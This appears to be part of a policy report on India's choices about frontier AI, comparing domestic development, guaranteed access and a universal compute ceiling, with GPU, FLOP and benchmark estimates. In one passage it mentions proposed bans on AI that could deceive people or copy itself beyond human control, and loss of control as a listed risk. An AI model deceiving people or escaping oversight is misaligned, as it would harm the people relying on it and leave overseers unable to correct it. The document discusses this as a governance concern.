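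Sarvam's own choices are also a warning. In November it announced a service for running open-weight models, several of them from China. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe the service in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* and blame the government for picking champions without creating the industry around them. Whatever the cause, a company with preferential access to state-backed processors sees good business in running models built by others.

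The case for building frontier AI depends most on whether India can reach the frontier and stay near it. If it can't, India would spend the money on a weaker system than the one a supplier might withdraw. Supporters of building would probably refuse a treaty that reserved frontier training for other countries, and would accept a universal ceiling only if it left India room to catch up.

### Use it widely, because the race costs too much

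On 10 June, two days before the cut-off, speakers at a conference in New Delhi urged India to skip foundation models (large, general-purpose models) and concentrate on frugal, sector-specific AI, according to ANI's *India’s AI Strategy* (2026). That argument became harder to make that week, but Raj (2026) made a similar one in July in *Sovereign AI*, a column in the Hindi edition of *Business Standard*. He wrote that the government should put its effort into people, financial reform, cooperation abroad and private innovation instead of its own model.

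Yadav (2026), who teaches at a business school in Mumbai, argues in *The fable lesson* that matching the best models would take far more computing power than India has and a domestic chip industry that does not yet exist. Trying anyway, he says, would draw money and attention away from what India does well. He sees India's real strength as its market, the largest for AI users and developers outside the United States and China. He cites a report that 41 percent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 percent in China and 19 percent in the United States. Because no global AI company can ignore such a market, he believes India can bargain.

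Yadav would use that bargaining power to press for lasting rules on fair access. He would also spread India's contracts across companies and countries, so that one export decision could not cut off a hospital's or bank's access to AI, and would subsidise models for farming, health, regional-language teaching and financial inclusion. He compares this approach to transport, where India built highways, railways and waterways instead of relying on just one.

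The companies' behaviour supports part of Yadav's case. On 3 December Business Today's *Anthropic to set up applied AI lab in India by early 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to open a laboratory in India and work with government and research bodies there, less than six months after shutting off its models. But the order in June came from the American government. India's large market gives it influence over companies, but affects Washington only if those companies lobby on India's behalf or India raises the matter in trade talks. Kapoor and Zutshi expect foreign customers to remain "a downstream priority in American political decisions". Yadav quotes Saket Dandotia of Onetab.ai, an Indian founder whose business the cut-off had hurt, as saying that diversification buys time but not independence. Yadav takes this as a reason to diversify, but it supports building frontier AI equally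 well.

Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India wants India to gain stronger leverage by making something the AI supply chain needs, which would give it a lasting negotiating position with the powers that control the models. He made this case in a chapter of the collection by Singh and colleagues, published on 30 April, before the cut-off. The chapter's title raises the question of whether India should prefer strategic leverage to "sovereignty moonshots". His main candidate is assembling, testing and packaging central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that work alongside AI processors. Demand for CPUs is rising as companies use more computing power to run models, and the work is easier than making the most advanced AI chips.

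Bhandari also sees an opportunity in Apple's supply chain. Apple already accounts for $50 billion of exports from India and buys chips from more than a dozen factories of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. India could move from assembling phones to supplying more of the chain. He suggests that the government start by collecting detailed data on demand for chips, circuit boards, cooling systems and transformers, much as the petroleum ministry made energy companies report their stocks during a supply crisis. He urges India to act early because its negotiating terms may worsen as frontier AI grows.

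A supplier has leverage when its customers have nowhere else to go, as with the most advanced chips. Bhandari recommends CPU packaging partly because it is easier, but easier work is also easier to move to another country, and he doesn't address this difficulty. His chapter, which Singh and colleagues publish as a proposal, includes no estimate of the share of the world's packaging India would need for a threat to withhold it to matter.

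Shreya Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, argues that full sovereignty is out of reach for even the most capable middle powers. Joshi, a junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds its own capacity in some areas, finds partners for the rest, and avoids giving any one partner too much power over it. Her example is a supercomputer that the Emirati company G42, a university in Abu Dhabi and the American chip firm Cerebras agreed to set up in India. It has Emirati funding and American chips, and Indian rules govern its data. It will perform eight exaflops, or 8 × 10^18 operations a second.

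The deal gives India a powerful computer on its own soil. It also adds a second partner while leaving India dependent on Washington, which could still refuse to license the next shipment of chips. The Emirates' experience shows how such dependence can develop. By Joshi's account, the Emirates reduced its ties to Chinese firms and drew closer to American companies after the Biden administration restricted exports to it in 2023 because of those ties. Joshi writes that this deepened its reliance on Washington, although its investments in the United States also won it some leverage and more reliable access.

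All three writers' arguments therefore depend on India keeping its access, or on whatever it has left after a cut-off being good enough. Technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's claim at Davos that small models can do 95 percent of the work would, if true, establish the second possibility. People who hold this view have good reason to bargain, because a credible access guarantee would give them most of what they want from a tiered order.

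### Waslekar's "AI of Humanity Agreement"

A third group wants India to seek a restraint on the leading states, which neither building frontier AI nor buying access to it would provide. The idea has to overcome an older suspicion of controls among developing countries. In an essay calling for a global compact on AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that representatives of the Global South at a technology summit feared that export controls, licensing requirements and a lack of computing power would hold back their development.

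In *India's AI Gambit*, an essay published in mid-2025, Sundeep Waslekar tries to design a limit on AI that would apply to all countries. Waslekar, who runs the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, thought that Indian policymakers had largely avoided the subject of AI that surpasses human intelligence, while the United States and China were quietly negotiating norms for it. He wrote that India should rally the Global South behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement". He calls the agreement "three-tier" because it has three parts, not because it ranks states.

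The first part is a ceiling on every country's computing power of 10^28 FLOP for training a model and 10^21 FLOP for running it (inference). Experts would have to validate the numbers, and auditors would check compliance. The ceiling would last ten years at first, with a review every five years. Waslekar says it is well above what GPT-5, then unreleased, was expected to need, and 100,000 times what India's language models used. Capital, energy, hardware and talent would limit India long before the ceiling did.

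He would then create the Global AI Accelerator (GAIA), a shared laboratory under international control with plenty of energy and money. It would be modelled on ITER, the international nuclear fusion project, and would work on advanced science, health, complexity and climate. Finally, India, Brazil and South Africa would each host a regional training centre, called a Continental Capacity Creation Cluster, to prepare people across the Global South to use and develop AI.

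Waslekar calls the proposal an "inverse" NPT because it would include every state on the same terms. He thinks the only losers would be a few very ambitious technology firms, mostly American and Chinese. India would assemble a core group with Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to negotiate it. He expects Washington and Beijing to be more receptive than people assume, because both are wary of ceding control to a few corporations.

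### Would the ceiling restrain the leaders or freeze their lead?

The ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would not have stopped anyone when Waslekar wrote. It is a hundred times the 10^26 FLOP at which California's law begins to apply. But Belfield thinks a single training run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, twenty times the ceiling. On that estimate, the leading companies would reach the ceiling before the end of the decade.

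India would not reach the ceiling within the ten-year term. Waslekar's ratio implies that Indian models used about 10^23 FLOP in 2025. If India doubled the size of its largest run every year, it would need about 17 years to reach the ceiling. The new Emirati-funded supercomputer, running at its rated speed, would need about 40 years to complete a run that large. So Waslekar is right that the ceiling would leave India room, and in computing power alone it would stop the gap from widening. Without a ceiling, a run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, two million times the size of India's in 2025.

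The leaders would still have better data, more experienced engineers and far more chips for running trained models. As Waslekar describes it, his ceiling would limit the size of each training run but not the number of runs, so a rich company could train dozens of models just below it.

The larger problem is that training methods improve. A model's capability depends roughly on the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the method, and the agreement caps only the computing. If, for illustration, efficiency doubled every year, a training run at the ceiling would after five years produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10^29 FLOP at the start, and after ten years one that would have needed 10^31. The leaders' systems would keep getting more capable even if the leaders obeyed the treaty throughout.

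To hold ability steady, the reviewers would have to halve the ceiling every year, to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP after five years and 10^25 after ten. India's growing training runs would then reach the falling ceiling after a little more than eight years, or sooner if methods improved faster. If India had the same methods as the leaders by then, it would have caught up, and the equal limit would be fair. But if the leaders had kept their best methods secret, India would have a worse model for the same amount of compute, and the ceiling would preserve their lead. The outcome would depend on how freely knowledge spread, which a compute limit does not regulate. GAIA could help if it published its methods, but ITER is not an encouraging model, since its members signed their agreement in 2006 and are still building the machine.

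The limit on inference needs more work, because Waslekar does not say whether 10^21 FLOP applies to one answer, one second or a system's whole life. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write about a page of text, so a limit per answer would affect almost nobody. A limit on total use would be far too tight, because the supercomputer planned for India would exhaust it in about two minutes.

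The claim that Waslekar's proposal inverts the NPT is only partly right. The same rule would apply to everyone, and it would mostly constrain the countries leading in AI. But the NPT gave its five nuclear states a reason to join by letting them keep their weapons, while Waslekar asks the leading countries to give something up and offers them little beyond some control over their own companies. Delay would make the problem worse, because companies might train models above the ceiling before the agreement took effect. Negotiators would then have to choose between destroying those models and letting their owners keep them, and the second option would recreate a privileged group.

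This view depends on India and its partners being able to get Washington and Beijing to accept a rule. Michael Kratsios's rejection of all global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit is strong evidence against this. The "minimum guardrails" on which Trump and Xi agreed in November, and OpenAI's call for limits the same month, make limits on the countries and companies leading in AI seem more plausible than they did in 2025, but in both cases they acted without India.

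Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) rely more on what India could do alone. In their January report, they argue that India, as a major customer, can set strict barriers to entry for dangerous models. They propose requiring a national security report for every model developed in India or imported. A class of "totally unacceptable" risks would cover systems that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, manipulate cyber security on a large scale, or deceive people and copy themselves beyond human control. Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser, writes in the foreword that India can "legitimately demand responsible behaviour" because it supplies customers, talent and data. India could adopt such rules without anyone's consent, but its hospitals and businesses would lose access to the models it barred, and developers could keep training them elsewhere.

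### Ajay Kumar and the debate on slowing AI

Calls to slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, became prominent in the Indian press in autumn 2026. In September, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to legislate on AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies. Ajay Kumar's column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), published in Business Standard on the eve of Gandhi's birthday, takes its title from the Sanskrit word for non-violence. Kumar sees danger both in superintelligence itself and in its concentration in two countries. He doubts that either country will slow down alone, since the other might surge ahead. He thinks countries without frontier AI need a voice in decisions to accelerate or constrain it, because the consequences would reach everyone.

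Kumar wants India to regulate AI systems by capability. The European Union's AI Act, he writes, mainly sorts them by how and where people use them. A customer-service system that learned to find and correct an organisation's errors by itself could therefore move from a minor use to a serious one without anyone reclassifying it. Under his proposal, requirements for testing, oversight and deployment would become stricter at each capability threshold, as they do for more dangerous pathogens in a laboratory. The IndiaAI Mission would pay for the testing, and regulators would have delegated power to act quickly, as aviation authorities do when a new fault appears. Abroad, India would organise countries outside the US-China axis to share information, verify claims and agree on common safeguards.

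This avoids the main flaw in Waslekar's ceiling, because a threshold based on what a system can do stays the same when methods improve. Such a threshold is harder to measure, since testers must find a dangerous ability before users do, whereas auditors can at least count chips. Kumar's plan would also bind the leaders less. India could refuse to let an untested foreign model operate in the country, but it would only encourage the United States and China to accept common principles. He thinks AI's advance is unlikely to stop.

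Kumar concedes the main objection, that India has no frontier AI and has more immediate needs in development and productivity. Analysts likewise told CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, that India's more immediate concern is wider adoption and managing its consequences (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026). Waslekar and colleagues found that many Indian policymakers regard existential risk as remote from jobs, inequality and digital inclusion. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, who researches the ethics of AI, told them that existential risk "will never be central to India's discourse". He worries about biased data, misuse of surveillance, opaque governance and fragile supply chains. Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist at IIT Madras, recalled that nuclear energy was once an existential threat too, and said that the threat remains but people have survived.

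Waslekar and colleagues answer by citing Chernobyl, Fukushima and Covid-19, which did enormous damage despite modern science. They also argue that terrorists targeting India have usually had to smuggle people and material across the border, but a group with help from AI might be able to make a pathogen inside the country, where the population is dense and rural health services are weak. This is a better reason for India to care about frontier risk than a general appeal to humanity's survival, but a weaker reason for a universal ceiling. A tiered order that let only a few well-guarded laboratories have such a model would also reduce the danger of it reaching terrorists.

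The reply about adoption and jobs explains why officials spend so little time on the subject, but it does not show that a limit would harm India. India is nowhere near the frontier, so it would lose little directly by agreeing to stay behind it. But Indian companies adapt models that others build, so a slower frontier could delay better and cheaper models for Indian farms and clinics. Campaigners for a limit would have to persuade New Delhi that the delay was worth it. They can cite one official text, the governance guidelines of November 2025, which list loss of control over AI among the risks India should manage.

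### Four questions that divide the three views

Much of this disagreement is about facts and forecasts, and evidence could change some minds. Four questions matter most:

- Can India reach the frontier? The case for building fails if it cannot, at a price India can pay, and the case for access loses much of its force if it can.
- Do promises of access hold? If American companies and governments can bind themselves, India has little reason to duplicate what they sell. The June cut-off is the main evidence against them.
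- What does the nuclear precedent teach? Kapoor and Zutshi take from it that denial can lead a country to develop its own technology, while Waslekar takes from it that India should oppose any treaty with a privileged group. Neither says much about what refusal cost.
- Which partners would back India? Waslekar's agreement needs a coalition strong enough to bring both leading powers to the table, and Yadav and Joshi need suppliers who would not all follow Washington's lead.

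## Could India build frontier AI on its own?

As of December 2026, India cannot build frontier AI on its own. Its largest home-grown language model took about one four-thousandth of the computing that a new frontier model probably needs. According to Joshi, American firms supplied all the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) in the government's shared pool in early 2026. But a state that promised never to train a frontier model would also give up doing so later, so India's prospects matter as much as its present position.

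### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. The first target was a public pool of at least 10,000 GPUs, according to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The budget also funds Indian models, start-ups and tools for safe AI.

The government takes bids from private companies to supply the GPUs instead of buying them itself. The lowest bid for each type of chip sets its price. By October 2026, fourteen companies had won places, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The lowest bids averaged about Rs 115 per GPU hour, and about Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100, a powerful chip from 2022. The government pays the supplier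 part of this, and the official price to users is Rs 65 an hour, according to PIB (2026), the government's press office.

The pool grew quickly at first, from 18,693 GPUs in the opening round to more than 38,000 by early 2026. In February the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised 20,000 more "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). By June the pool had reached only a little over 45,000, according to PIB's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026). In October the ministry was running a tender for another 10,000.

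India does not fully use the chips it has. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. The government therefore plans to let suppliers sell computing to customers anywhere in the world, and in the latest round it will buy five years of GPU time from the winners. By August it had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, which 45,000 GPUs could supply in under nine days. That total probably leaves out some of the model developers' allotments, because the 4,096 H100s that the Mission allotted to the developer Sarvam AI in 2025 would exceed it in about three months of continuous use. Still, a shortage of chips does not hold back most Indian users today.

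The state will own one sizeable machine outright. It has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10^18 operations a second) for a government data centre in Delhi, according to a reply to Parliament reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is roughly the rated peak speed of 1,100 H100s, if both figures use the same number format.

The second phase of the IndiaAI Mission has been slow to arrive. In January Vaishnaw said the first phase would end in five or six months and a better-funded one would follow (Athrady, *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*). At the February summit he described its aims as research, wider use of AI and help for small firms (Telecom Live, *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0*, 2026). After the American cut-off in June, the government asked NITI Aayog to find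 the gaps in its strategy. Rakshit Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* says the advice could lead to a larger Mission or a separate programme, and also mentions more data centres to keep processing inside India. None of these aims is to build a frontier model, and October's tender still came under the original budget of Rs 10,372 crore.

### What Indian developers have built

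The Mission received 506 applications to build foundation models and chose 20. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. This gives India a wide range of models but divides a modest budget among many teams.

Sarvam AI, based in Bengaluru, built the largest, Sarvam-105B. It has 105 billion parameters but uses only about 10.3 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one), which saves a great deal of computing. The company trained it from scratch in India on 12 trillion tokens, using chips from the Mission, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. A smaller model, Sarvam-30B, uses 2.4 billion parameters per token and was trained on 16 trillion tokens. Both are open-weight, and the licence for the larger one, given in Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, lets anyone modify the model and sell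 the result.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per active parameter per token. Sarvam-105B has about 10.3 billion active parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting the later stages of training. California's threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 FLOP, is about 135 times higher.

Such a run is cheap. An H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 515,000 hours for it, which would cost about Rs 72 million at the lowest bid price. A developer's total bill is many times larger, because engineers run experiments first and some runs fail. The Mission granted Sarvam a subsidy of about Rs 990 million in 2025. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Pratyush Kumar puts the discount at 40 percent. At that rate, the subsidy implies computing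 worth nearly Rs 2.5 billion.

For that money, Sarvam got a model that is good for its size. The table compares the February 2026 release with three models released between April and August 2025: an open-weight model from OpenAI and two closed American models. Sarvam AI reported the scores, which are percentages.

| Test | Sarvam-105B | GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | o4-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
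| AIME 25 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 90.0 | 92.7 | 70.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Tau2 (multi-step tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 68.1 | 66.6 |

The Indian model was within a few points of the best of these in mathematics and science, but far behind in software repair. Frontier models have had much of their economic effect in software. Anthropic had reported a score of 49 on the software repair test in October 2024, so Sarvam was at least sixteen months behind on this measure when it released its model. In November 2025 Anthropic's best model scored about 81 on the same test. That month Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which Sarvam-105B later scored 11.2.

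Sarvam released an upgrade to its open-source model on 22 November 2026. The model's average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9 in nine months, and its price fell from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens, according to 葉 (2026) in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. Kanchwala reports that it is level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) on those tests and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). A compressed version fits on a single graphics card. This is real progress, but Flash-Lite is one of Google's lightweight, low-cost models, so matching it does not show that Sarvam could match the systems that governments might want to restrict.

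The Indian models do best in Indian languages. Sarvam-105B won 90 percent of head-to-head comparisons on a test of 110 prompts translated into 22 languages, each in two scripts. Sarvam needed American models even for this test, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write the reference answers and Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. Chariot-1, a more recent model from the Mission, represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with a shared alphabet of 350 letters. It can encode Indian text in as little as 40 percent of the tokens OpenAI's system needs, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Using fewer tokens makes answers cheaper, and American companies have had little reason to do this work.

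Most of the other models are specialised. ZenteiQ's Dhīr models have two and five billion parameters and can run offline on a phone, while Soket's EKA-1 covers all 22 of India's scheduled languages and is meant for coding and reasoning, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Avataar.ai's Varya is a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video. The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, launched Varya on 12 June, the day of the American cut-off, and said it showed that India "won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature", as The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) reported.

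### How long would a frontier run take?

Suppose that 38,000 chips, all as fast as an H100, worked as one cluster. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in a large training run perhaps 40 percent of that does useful work, or 4 × 10^14. The cluster would then manage:

38,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

At that speed, the Indian cluster could repeat the main training run of Sarvam-105B in about 14 hours. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the largest run then known. The cluster would need about 380 days to do the same amount of computation.

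Frontier developers seldom publish the size of their newest training runs, so any figure for late 2026 is an estimate. If the largest runs grew steadily from Grok 4 to the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Belfield thinks possible by 2030, they grew about three and a half times a year and have now reached roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A run that size would take the cluster 2,300 days, or more than six years, and its chips would be obsolete by then. With 45,000 chips it would take a little over five years. To finish in 100 days, which is closer to normal practice, India would need about 870,000 chips of this speed, nearly twenty times its present pool.

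The real position is worse because the pool belongs to more than a dozen companies and is spread over several sites. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and links between distant buildings are far slower than the cables inside one. The pool also mixes chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, which need different software. Some of AMD's are faster than an H100 on paper, but Intel's Gaudi 2 is older. The same run would take more than sixteen years on just the 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s (a version with more memory) from the first round.

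To give one developer the whole pool of chips, the government would also have to take them away from the start-ups, universities and other model builders it set up the Mission to serve.

Money is less of an obstacle than these times suggest. At Rs 140 an hour, a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about Rs 290 billion, which is nearly three times the Mission's entire budget but only a little over half of the annual fund that T.V. Mohandas Pai has called for. The developer would also have to pay for experiments, data and staff, and would face all these costs again for the next model. India could find the money if it treated frontier AI as a national priority on the scale of its chip programme, but it has not done so.

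### Engineers in India and researchers abroad

Indian officials often cite Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy ranking, whose November 2025 edition put India third in the world. The ranking combines dozens of indicators, such as research papers, patents, investment, skills and government policy, into a single score. India scored about 22 out of 100, far behind China at about 37 and the United States at 79. A country with many programmers and projects can score well on many of these indicators without having a laboratory that could train a frontier model. India was the second-largest contributor to AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, according to India's Press Information Bureau, but this is much stronger evidence about its programmers than about its researchers.

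The Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, an American think tank, is a better guide to the top of the profession. It followed researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2019 nearly all the top researchers with a first degree from India were working abroad. In 2022 about a fifth were in India. People who had left and come back can only be part of that fifth, so few returned. These figures are four years old, and the share in India may have kept rising.

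India's technology services industry employs about 5.8 million people, according to The Tribune's *India’s AI ambition faces structural limits*, but few of them do work that prepares them for a frontier laboratory. Much of the industry's work is entry-level coding and testing, which AI is already changing. A frontier developer needs perhaps a few thousand people, including some who have kept a very large training run going when hardware failed or the model stopped improving. Engineers learn this mostly by doing it, and so far they have had to go to California, London or China to get that experience. Sarvam said in July that it would open an office in the United States to attract back researchers of Indian origin, according to 金融界's *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (2026).

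The emigrants are also the best reason to think India could catch up. China's laboratories drew heavily on people who had studied or worked in the United States. An Indian laboratory could recruit from a large diaspora if it had enough chips. Without them, ambitious researchers would have to take a pay cut and would have little reason to join other than patriotism.

### Who would own the private data centres?

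Private investors plan to spend far more than the Mission. Vaishnaw said at the February summit that he expected over $200 billion of AI investment within two years, according to DQIndia's *India to add 20,000 GPUs beyond existing 38,000* (2026). The two largest pledges came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance Industries, which promised $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group, which promised $100 billion by 2035. These pledges total $210 billion, but over a much longer period than the minister's two years, and companies can delay or shrink such plans if demand is weaker than expected.

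If these centres are built, they could hold many times the Mission's 45,000 GPUs. In an emergency, the government could order a company in India to give priority to a national project. But the owners are building them for rental income, and the highest-paying customers are likely to be American AI companies. The Mission's own suppliers have already asked to sell abroad.

Foreign firms will also own part of the capacity. Google is spending $15 billion on an AI hub at Visakhapatnam and would decide who uses its machines there. G42, the Emirati company behind the planned supercomputer, intends to build, own and operate such facilities for national governments, according to Joshi, so a foreign company would run the supercomputer that India hosts.

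The most advanced chips in India's data centres will be American designs for years to come, so the centres remain exposed to American export rules regardless of who owns them.

### Chips and electricity

The ministry has acknowledged that GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country", in a statement quoted in TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The ministry did not name the country, but Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced GPUs.

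India is spending heavily to become a chip maker. In July 2026 the government approved Rs 1.275 trillion for the second stage of its semiconductor programme, about twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. It has approved 12 manufacturing projects so far, with Rs 1.64 trillion of promised investment, and three have begun commercial production. But nine of the 12 are packaging plants, which encase and connect chips that others have made. Two are for compound semiconductors, which have uses such as power electronics. Only one is a conventional silicon plant, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026).

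That plant, which Tata is building in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, will make chips at 28 nanometres and above (smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips). Factories reached 28 nanometres around 2011, and Nvidia's H100 uses a process several generations newer. India is stronger in design. Its engineers have designed chips that were made at 12 nanometres, and in November Vaishnaw announced that the government was finalising a plan for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. A competitive GPU would still need a foreign factory, probably in Taiwan, and the American software and equipment that the whole industry relies on. So an Indian GPU could free India from Nvidia's prices but would not protect it from a determined export ban within the next decade.

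Electricity is a smaller problem, and the one India could most easily solve for itself. The 870,000 chips in the example above would draw about 1.2 gigawatts with their cooling, and newer chips would need less for the same work. India's total generating capacity is over 500 gigawatts, and Reliance and Adani both produce energy on a large scale, but the country lacks large sites with a steady supply. India's data centres have a combined capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts, up from less than 0.4 in 2020, and that includes the machines that run banks and websites. One training site would need about three-quarters as much power as the whole industry has today. The five-gigawatt centre that Belfield expects by 2030 would need more than three times the industry's current capacity.

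### How closely could India follow?

Optimists reply that India doesn't need to lead in AI because it can follow cheaply. Vaishnaw made this argument in 2025, saying that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its model on just 2,000 GPUs, according to CIO Tech Outlook's *India advances AI mission with indigenous models and enhanced GPU power*. He was right about the number of GPUs used in the final training run, but DeepSeek's published cost left out earlier research and experiments.

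Better training methods would help India catch up by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that requirement fell threefold each year, close to what Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024. The 38,000-chip cluster could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. India could then match a model that takes 3 × 10^27 FLOP today in a little under three years, or in about four if a developer could use only a quarter of the pool. If the pool also grew three and a half times a year, as fast as the leaders' training runs, the wait would fall to less than a year and a half, and India could stay that far behind without slipping further. But India would have to multiply its chips every year and learn new methods as they appeared. Neither is assured at present, since the pool grew by less than a fifth between early 2026 and June, and leading laboratories keep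 many of their methods secret.

Sarvam's next model is a test of this. In July the company said it would train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and sell it at a fifth of its global rivals' prices, as Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. Sarvam aims to finish by the end of January 2027 and to compete with the world's leading models in coding, cyber security and science. The Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model of that size in July 2025, and by the rule of thumb, training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ideal cluster could do that in a little over two days, so it is easily within India's means. But it is only a thousandth of the compute estimated for a current frontier run, so a trillion parameters alone will not put Sarvam at the frontier.

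Open-weight models offer a shorter route, because India can run them without training anything. The best are Chinese and trail the leading American models by months rather than years. Sarvam runs them through a service called Token Factory, using GPUs it obtained without government support. Pratyush Kumar defends the service by saying that many businesses need their data to stay in India, and he says the company still aims to train its own models. This route depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their models. They could stop for commercial reasons, or because Beijing agreed with Washington that the most capable models were too dangerous to release.

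Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can also save a follower much of the work of producing good answers itself. But it requires access to the stronger model, and the leading American companies' terms forbid using their output to build a competitor. It also tends to copy the stronger model's skill at common tasks but miss its rarer abilities. Sarvam wrote its own training answers for Sarvam-105B, which was slower but left it with engineers who understand the whole process.

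Following behind the frontier is good enough for most of what India wants from AI. A farmers' advice service or a court translation system does not need the best model in the world, and a delay of a year or two would matter little. But the delay is dangerous when a rival already has a better model. If an attacker's AI can find flaws in Indian banking software that India's own AI cannot, gaining the same ability eighteen months later would not protect the banks in the meantime.

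### What a lower tier would take away

India's loss would depend on where the limit was set. A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, with chips and open-weight models still available, would not affect anything Indian developers do today. Sarvam would need about 135 times the compute of its largest training run to reach that limit. If it quadrupled its training compute every year, which is faster than the leading developers' estimated pace, it would get there in the second half of 2029.

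A rule that rationed chips, or stopped companies from publishing the weights of strong models, would immediately reduce what India can run in its own data centres. India is beginning to treat that capacity as a matter of security. The government may soon ask defence and aerospace bodies to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026). India can already train small and medium-sized models, and it would have good reason to refuse any arrangement that limited this ability.

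A pure limit on frontier training would take away an option India might want later. The value of that option is hard to judge, because it would be large if the most capable systems came to determine economic or military power, and small if Vaishnaw is right that small models will do nearly everything. India isn't yet spending enough to use the option and might never do so. But the option is hard to recover once lost, because the researchers who could have used it go elsewhere and the industry that would have supplied them never forms. A limit that expired after five years would therefore harm India much less than a permanent one.

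Accepting a second rank would also be a symbolic loss, and politicians may feel it first, given Narendra Modi's talk of a place in the top three. Such symbols can be embarrassing. The Tribune recalled that a university at the February summit showed off an "indigenous" robot that turned out within hours to be a commercially available Chinese robot dog. But voters would notice a second rank written into a treaty, while few of them ever see a gap in computing power.

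## Can India rely on promises of access to American AI?

India cannot build frontier AI by itself for now, so it has to get the most capable systems from others, mostly American companies. Washington has moved twice to restrict India's access to American AI technology. In January 2025 it issued caps on the number of advanced chips India could buy, but they never took effect. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, which were available again within three weeks.

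### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). It required exporters to get a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, while sales to China, Russia, Iran and other states under American arms embargoes remained nearly banned. India was not singled out, but placed in a middle group with every other country, including Poland and Israel. The rule also covered model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

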